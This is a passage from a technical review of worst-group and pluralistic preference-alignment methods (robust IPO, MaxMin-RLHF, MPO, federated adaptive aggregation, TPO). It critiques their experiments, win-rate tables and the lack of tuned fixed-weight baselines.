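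The only trained baseline is ordinary IPO, which differs from the robust version in its learning rate as well as its weights. The robust runs started with twice the learning rate, although the researchers tuned each method separately. The robust runs also reduced the learning rate when the worst group's validation loss stopped improving, while the ordinary runs reduced it when the average loss did. Without a comparison that uses the worst group's loss to schedule training with fixed weights, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from changing the weights.

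Ramesh and colleagues credit the schedule's cuts to both step sizes with keeping training stable, but they show no run without the cuts, so it is unclear whether the weights would have oscillated or collapsed under constant step sizes.

The prompts name the country, so the five groups don't compete for one answer to the same prompt. The experiment therefore shows that responsive weights can help a small model divide its capacity more evenly, but it provides little evidence about groups that must share an answer.

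### Win rates for hard switching

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on GPT-2, which they trained to write film reviews. The majority group, with 80% of the data, preferred positive reviews, and the minority preferred short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. But the two groups hardly conflicted. The majority was nearly indifferent to length and the minority to sentiment, so one policy could satisfy both.

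The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and three pairs of simulated user groups. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the trained model's answers with the original model's on 50 prompts, judging by each group's preferences. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the trained model won, with the majority group first. The ratios compare the sizes of the two groups in the data for a single reward model.

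| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward model, 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward model, 2:1 | 57.8 / 44.0 | 55.6 / 51.7 | 55.6 / 48.9 |
| Single reward model, 6:1 | 54.8 / 48.0 | 52.1 / 49.4 | 58.1 / 46.7 |
| Single reward model, 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

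The minority's results at 10:1 fit the earlier finding that the reward model's accuracy on the minority fell from 70% to 42% as the ratio rose from 1:1 to 10:1. MaxMin-RLHF and balanced data both avoid this drop. Averaged over the three pairs, the win rate of the worse-off group is 45.4% at 10:1, 52.8% at 1:1 and 55.9% with MaxMin-RLHF. Balancing the data therefore achieves about 70% of MaxMin-RLHF's improvement over the 10:1 result.

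The remaining three points could easily be noise. With 50 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven points. The minority's results for the first pair also vary irregularly, from 44% at 2:1 to 48% at 6:1 and 45% at 10:1. If the three points are real, they could come from having separate reward models, from switching between them, or from both. Training on the plain average of the two reward models would have distinguished between these explanations.

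The win rates also show that the groups agreed about many answers. If two groups disagreed about every comparison, their win rates would add up to 100%. The MaxMin-RLHF win rates for the first pair add up to 117.5%, so, ignoring ties, both groups must have preferred the trained model's answer on at least 17.5% of the prompts.

The main results include no repeated runs and no record of which group the rule selected at each step, so they can't show whether training alternated between the groups, as the theory predicts near balance, or stayed on one.

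### MPO and the cost of the loop

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, describe MaxMin-RLHF as computationally demanding and unstable. They attribute the instability to competing objectives but don't measure it. They also overstate the computation required by writing that the method needs several full rounds of RLHF. The published algorithm needs several reward models but only one run of PPO.

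Their alternative avoids the feedback loop by training the policies first. It uses DPO to train a separate policy π_k for each group and then combines them:

π(y|x) ∝ Π π_k(y|x)^(w_k).

This formula gives the best policy for any weights, so only the weights remain to be found. Wang and colleagues update the weights multiplicatively and use their average over the run. The problem of finding the weights is convex, so averaging works even if the individual weights oscillate.

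MPO also puts the groups' rewards on a more comparable scale. From each reward r it subtracts β · log E[exp(r/β)], where the average is over the reference policy's answers. Adding 5 to every reward in one group's model then has no effect, which fixes a weakness of hard switching. After this subtraction, the objective for group k, including the KL penalty, equals

−β · KL(π ‖ π_k).

MPO minimizes the trained policy's largest divergence from any group's own policy. This makes it a form of excess-loss training with a separate reference for each group, so a group with noisy labels doesn't gain weight just because its loss is high.

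Suppose one group's policy gives the faith-based answer 90% of the time and another's gives it 40% of the time. MPO puts a weight of about 0.46 on the first policy, and the combined policy gives the faith-based answer about 69% of the time. The combined policy's divergence from each group's policy is 0.17.

In a test on Llama 3.2-3B with film reviews, the weight on positive sentiment converged to 0.386. Wang and colleagues compared this learned weight with fixed weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and the learned weight had the best worst-case objective. But the fixed weight of 0.4 is so close to 0.386 that the two policies must be nearly the same. A short search over fixed weights would therefore have worked almost as well here.

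A second test used Qwen 2.5-7B and replaced the groups of people with three qualities of an answer. The baselines were MaxMin-RLHF and Reward Soups, which averages the parameters of separately trained models with equal weights. The table shows percentage win rates against the original model, as judged by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

| KL strength | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
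| β = 0.1 | Reward Soups | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 |
| β = 0.1 | MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 |
| β = 0.1 | MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 |
| β = 0.5 | Reward Soups | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 |
| β = 0.5 | MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 |
| β = 0.5 | MPO | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 |

At β = 0.1, equal merging beat hard switching on all three qualities, and at β = 0.5 its lowest score was higher. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting, because MaxMin-RLHF used ready-made reward models while the other two methods learned directly from preference data. All three methods made the model less helpful at β = 0.1, so none of them kept its weakest quality from declining at that setting.

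The weights converged in Wang and colleagues' plots, but the policies were already fixed, so the plots don't show whether weights converge when the policy changes along with them. A practical drawback is that the method has to keep every group's policy in memory to produce an answer.

### Adaptive weights, the minimum and the average

Two studies compare weighting rules more directly, using federated training, in which each group keeps its own data and sends only scores to a central server. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO. They used the same opinion survey as Ramesh and colleagues, but included all its countries. The model had to predict either the share of people who choose each answer or the order of the answers by popularity. A small model,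 PluralLLM, estimated each country's opinions, and a country's reward measured how well the prediction matched that estimate.

The server turned the countries' rewards for each response into a single number by taking the minimum, the average, the maximum or an adaptive combination. The adaptive rule works as follows:

1. Keep a record h_g of how well the model has matched each group in the past.
2. Give each group a weight α_g proportional to exp((1 − h_g)/0.1).
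3. Combine the N groups' rewards into log[(1/N) · Σ exp(α_g · r_g)].
4. Use the plain average instead if the rewards are already similar enough.

The test in step 4 uses a fairness index, which is the average of 1/(1 + v²) over all questions, where v is the standard deviation of the groups' rewards divided by their mean. The index equals 1 when all groups get the same reward. The 2025 study switches to the plain average when the index reaches 0.9, which allows a standard deviation of up to a third of the mean.

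That threshold probably disabled the adaptive rule in some of the experiments. When the researchers measured rewards by Wasserstein distance or cosine similarity, two ways of comparing distributions, the index was already 0.98 or 0.97 before PPO began, so the adaptive rule would have been the same as averaging from the start. Consistent with this, the worst group scored 0.21 on one ranking measure under both rules with the Wasserstein reward, and 0.19 under both with the cosine reward. The paper nevertheless credits the adaptive weights with improving on averaging in these experiments.

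The rules did differ on the ranking task. The table shows results for the Borda score, which gives more credit for placing the most popular answers correctly.

| Rule | Fairness index | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The adaptive rule had the highest average score, but the worst group scored highest under plain averaging. The text gives the adaptive rule's worst-group score as 0.61, but the table lists 0.61 as its average score. The paper reports no repeated runs, so a difference of 0.02 between worst-group scores may be due to chance.

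In a follow-up, *APPA*, the same researchers (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) tested the adaptive rule more thoroughly. They raised the threshold to 0.99, trained three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, and added a survey of demographic groups within the United States. On the international survey, when the task was to predict the share of people choosing each answer, the adaptive rule had the highest average score and the highest worst-group score for all three models.

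| Model | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.861 | 0.843 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.848 | 0.834 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.824 | 0.809 |

The adaptive weights stay fairly even when the groups' scores are this close. A gap of 0.018 in past scores, like the one between Gemma's worst group and its average, gives the lower-scoring group only about 20% more weight. Like the softmax weights with moving averages in the previous section, the rule uses a moving average instead of a running total, so it can't build up a long-lasting imbalance, and weight collapse is unlikely at these scores.

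Across all the tests, Srewa and colleagues report worst-group scores up to 28% higher than with averaging. But in the test above, the adaptive rule also had a higher average score than the rule that maximises the average. This could not happen if both runs had reached their best solutions and these carried over to new questions. The averaging runs may have stopped short of their optimum or generalised worse, or the difference may be due to chance. Part of the adaptive rule's advantage may therefore come from how the training went, not from a better compromise between groups.

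One possible cause is the size of the reward. With eight equally weighted groups, raising every group's reward from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the average by 0.1 but the adaptive reward by only 0.0125. The KL penalty in the published objective doesn't shrink in proportion, so it has about eight times as much influence relative to the reward under the adaptive rule. When the fairness index crosses the threshold, the reward becomes about eight times as sensitive to changes in the group rewards. An averaging run with a stronger KL penalty would show whether this matters.

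### How the minimum rule can hurt the worst group

*APPA* reports that the minimum rule often had a high fairness index but a lower worst-group score than the adaptive rule, even though the minimum rule is meant to help the worst group. This is partly because the rule takes the lowest reward separately for each question, while the worst-group score is the lowest of the groups' averages over all questions.

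Suppose there are two groups and two questions.

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards of A and B on question 1 | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| Rewards of A and B on question 2 | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| Average of the lowest rewards | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Worst-group score | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Fairness index | 0.92 | 1 |

The minimum rule chooses policy 2, which has a perfect fairness index, although both groups do better on average under policy 1. MaxMin-RLHF would choose policy 1 because it compares the groups' average rewards. The minimum rule's weak results in these studies are therefore not direct evidence against the worst-group objective.

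The fairness index makes the results harder to interpret because it measures only how similar the groups' rewards are. If every group had a reward of 0.3 on every question, the index would be 1. A model trained with the minimum rule may also learn more slowly, because an answer that is better for every group except the lowest-scoring one earns no extra reward.

The minimum rule sometimes did better than the adaptive one. When Llama-3.2-3B ranked answers for the American groups, the worst group scored 0.294 under the minimum rule and 0.285 under the adaptive rule, although the minimum rule's average was much lower, at 0.434 compared with 0.499. When Qwen3-0.6B predicted the American groups' answers, the minimum rule had the higher average, at 0.823 compared with 0.780.

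All these scores measure agreement with PluralLLM's estimates of group opinion, and the same estimates supplied the rewards during training. If the estimates for a small group are poor, a high score doesn't mean the model represents that group well.

### Group weights that stay near the data

A developer can also limit the group weights directly. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) extends DPO to prepare a model for changes in the mix of groups, in the prompts and in the preferences themselves. It keeps the group weights within a set distance ρ of the groups' shares of the training data. For a fixed policy, the worst case moves a total weight of ρ from the groups with the lowest losses to the group with the highest loss.

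In the five-country survey, China has 12% of the data, so with ρ = 0.1 its weight could not exceed 22%. This limit keeps the weight from collapsing onto a small group, but it also restricts how much that group can be helped. In the two-group example with c = 2 and equal shares, reaching the worst-group solution requires ρ to be at least 0.25. The weights can still change suddenly, because when a different group becomes the worst, the worst-case weights move the whole amount ρ to it at once.

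TPO also allows for a share q of the preference labels being wrong. It adds q · m to the loss when m, the DPO margin multiplied by β, is positive. The loss then reaches its minimum at m = log((1 − q)/q), or about 2.2 when q is 10%, so DPO gets a finite target like IPO's. But this term also raises the group's loss floor, to 0.33 when q is 10% and 0.50 when it is 20%. If a developer sets a higher q for a group with noisier labels, that group will get more weight, as any group with a high loss floor does.

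Jian and Yang prove that, for a log-linear policy, the error in the learned parameters shrinks at least as fast as about n^(−1/4), where n is the number of examples in the smallest group. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many examples. The theorem concerns the exact solution, so it doesn't show whether the weights would oscillate during training. In experiments with changed test data, they report that TPO matched or beat ordinary DPO and other robust versions of it.

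### The missing fixed-weight baseline

For convex losses, any worst-group equilibrium includes a set of fixed weights. In the two-group example with c = 2, training with constant weights of 1/4 and 3/4 leads to the same policy as a feedback loop that converges. When the losses have enough curvature, as they do there, the main benefit of responsive weights is that the developer doesn't have to know the right values in advance. A fair test should therefore compare responsive weights with fixed weights tuned on validation data.

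| Study | Largest model | Groups | Closest fixed-weight comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramesh and colleagues | Gemma-2B | Five countries | Ordinary IPO; inverse-size weights in synthetic tests only |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Tulu2-7B | Two simulated user groups | One reward model trained on balanced data |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen 2.5-7B | Three qualities of an answer | Equal merging; six fixed weights in a smaller test |
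| Srewa and colleagues, 2025 | Gemma-2-2B | Countries | Average reward |
| Srewa and colleagues, *APPA* | Llama-3.2-3B | Countries and American demographic groups | Average reward |

Only the smaller test in *MPO* includes a search over fixed weights, and there a fixed weight came very close to the learned one. Research on classifiers gives another reason for caution. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) found that simply balancing the classes or groups did about as well as specialised methods. Sagawa and colleagues' results partly agree, since equal sampling accounted for most of group DRO's gain on their two image tasks but none of it on their sentence task.

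Tuning the weights takes little compute for two groups, where steps of 0.1 give 11 combinations. For five groups, the same steps give 1,001, so a full search is impractical. A test that needs less compute would be to train a new model with the average weights from one run of the loop, as *DoReMi* does. If the new model did as well on the worst group, the loop would be useful for finding the weights rather than for changing them during training.

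There is even less direct evidence about the loop itself. Ramesh and colleagues plot the group weights while a language model is training, but their schedule keeps reducing both step sizes. *MPO* plots the weights only for policies that no longer change. The 2025 federated study reports final scores but not the adaptive weights. The clearest oscillation in a preference-trained language model still comes from the safety experiment by Li and colleagues, who used one constraint instead of several groups and chose large steps to provoke oscillation.

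The largest models in the table have 7 billion parameters, and many of the tests involve choosing or ranking survey answers. Larger models might reduce competition between groups that differ only in how hard their preferences are to learn, but not conflicts between groups that want different answers to the same prompt.
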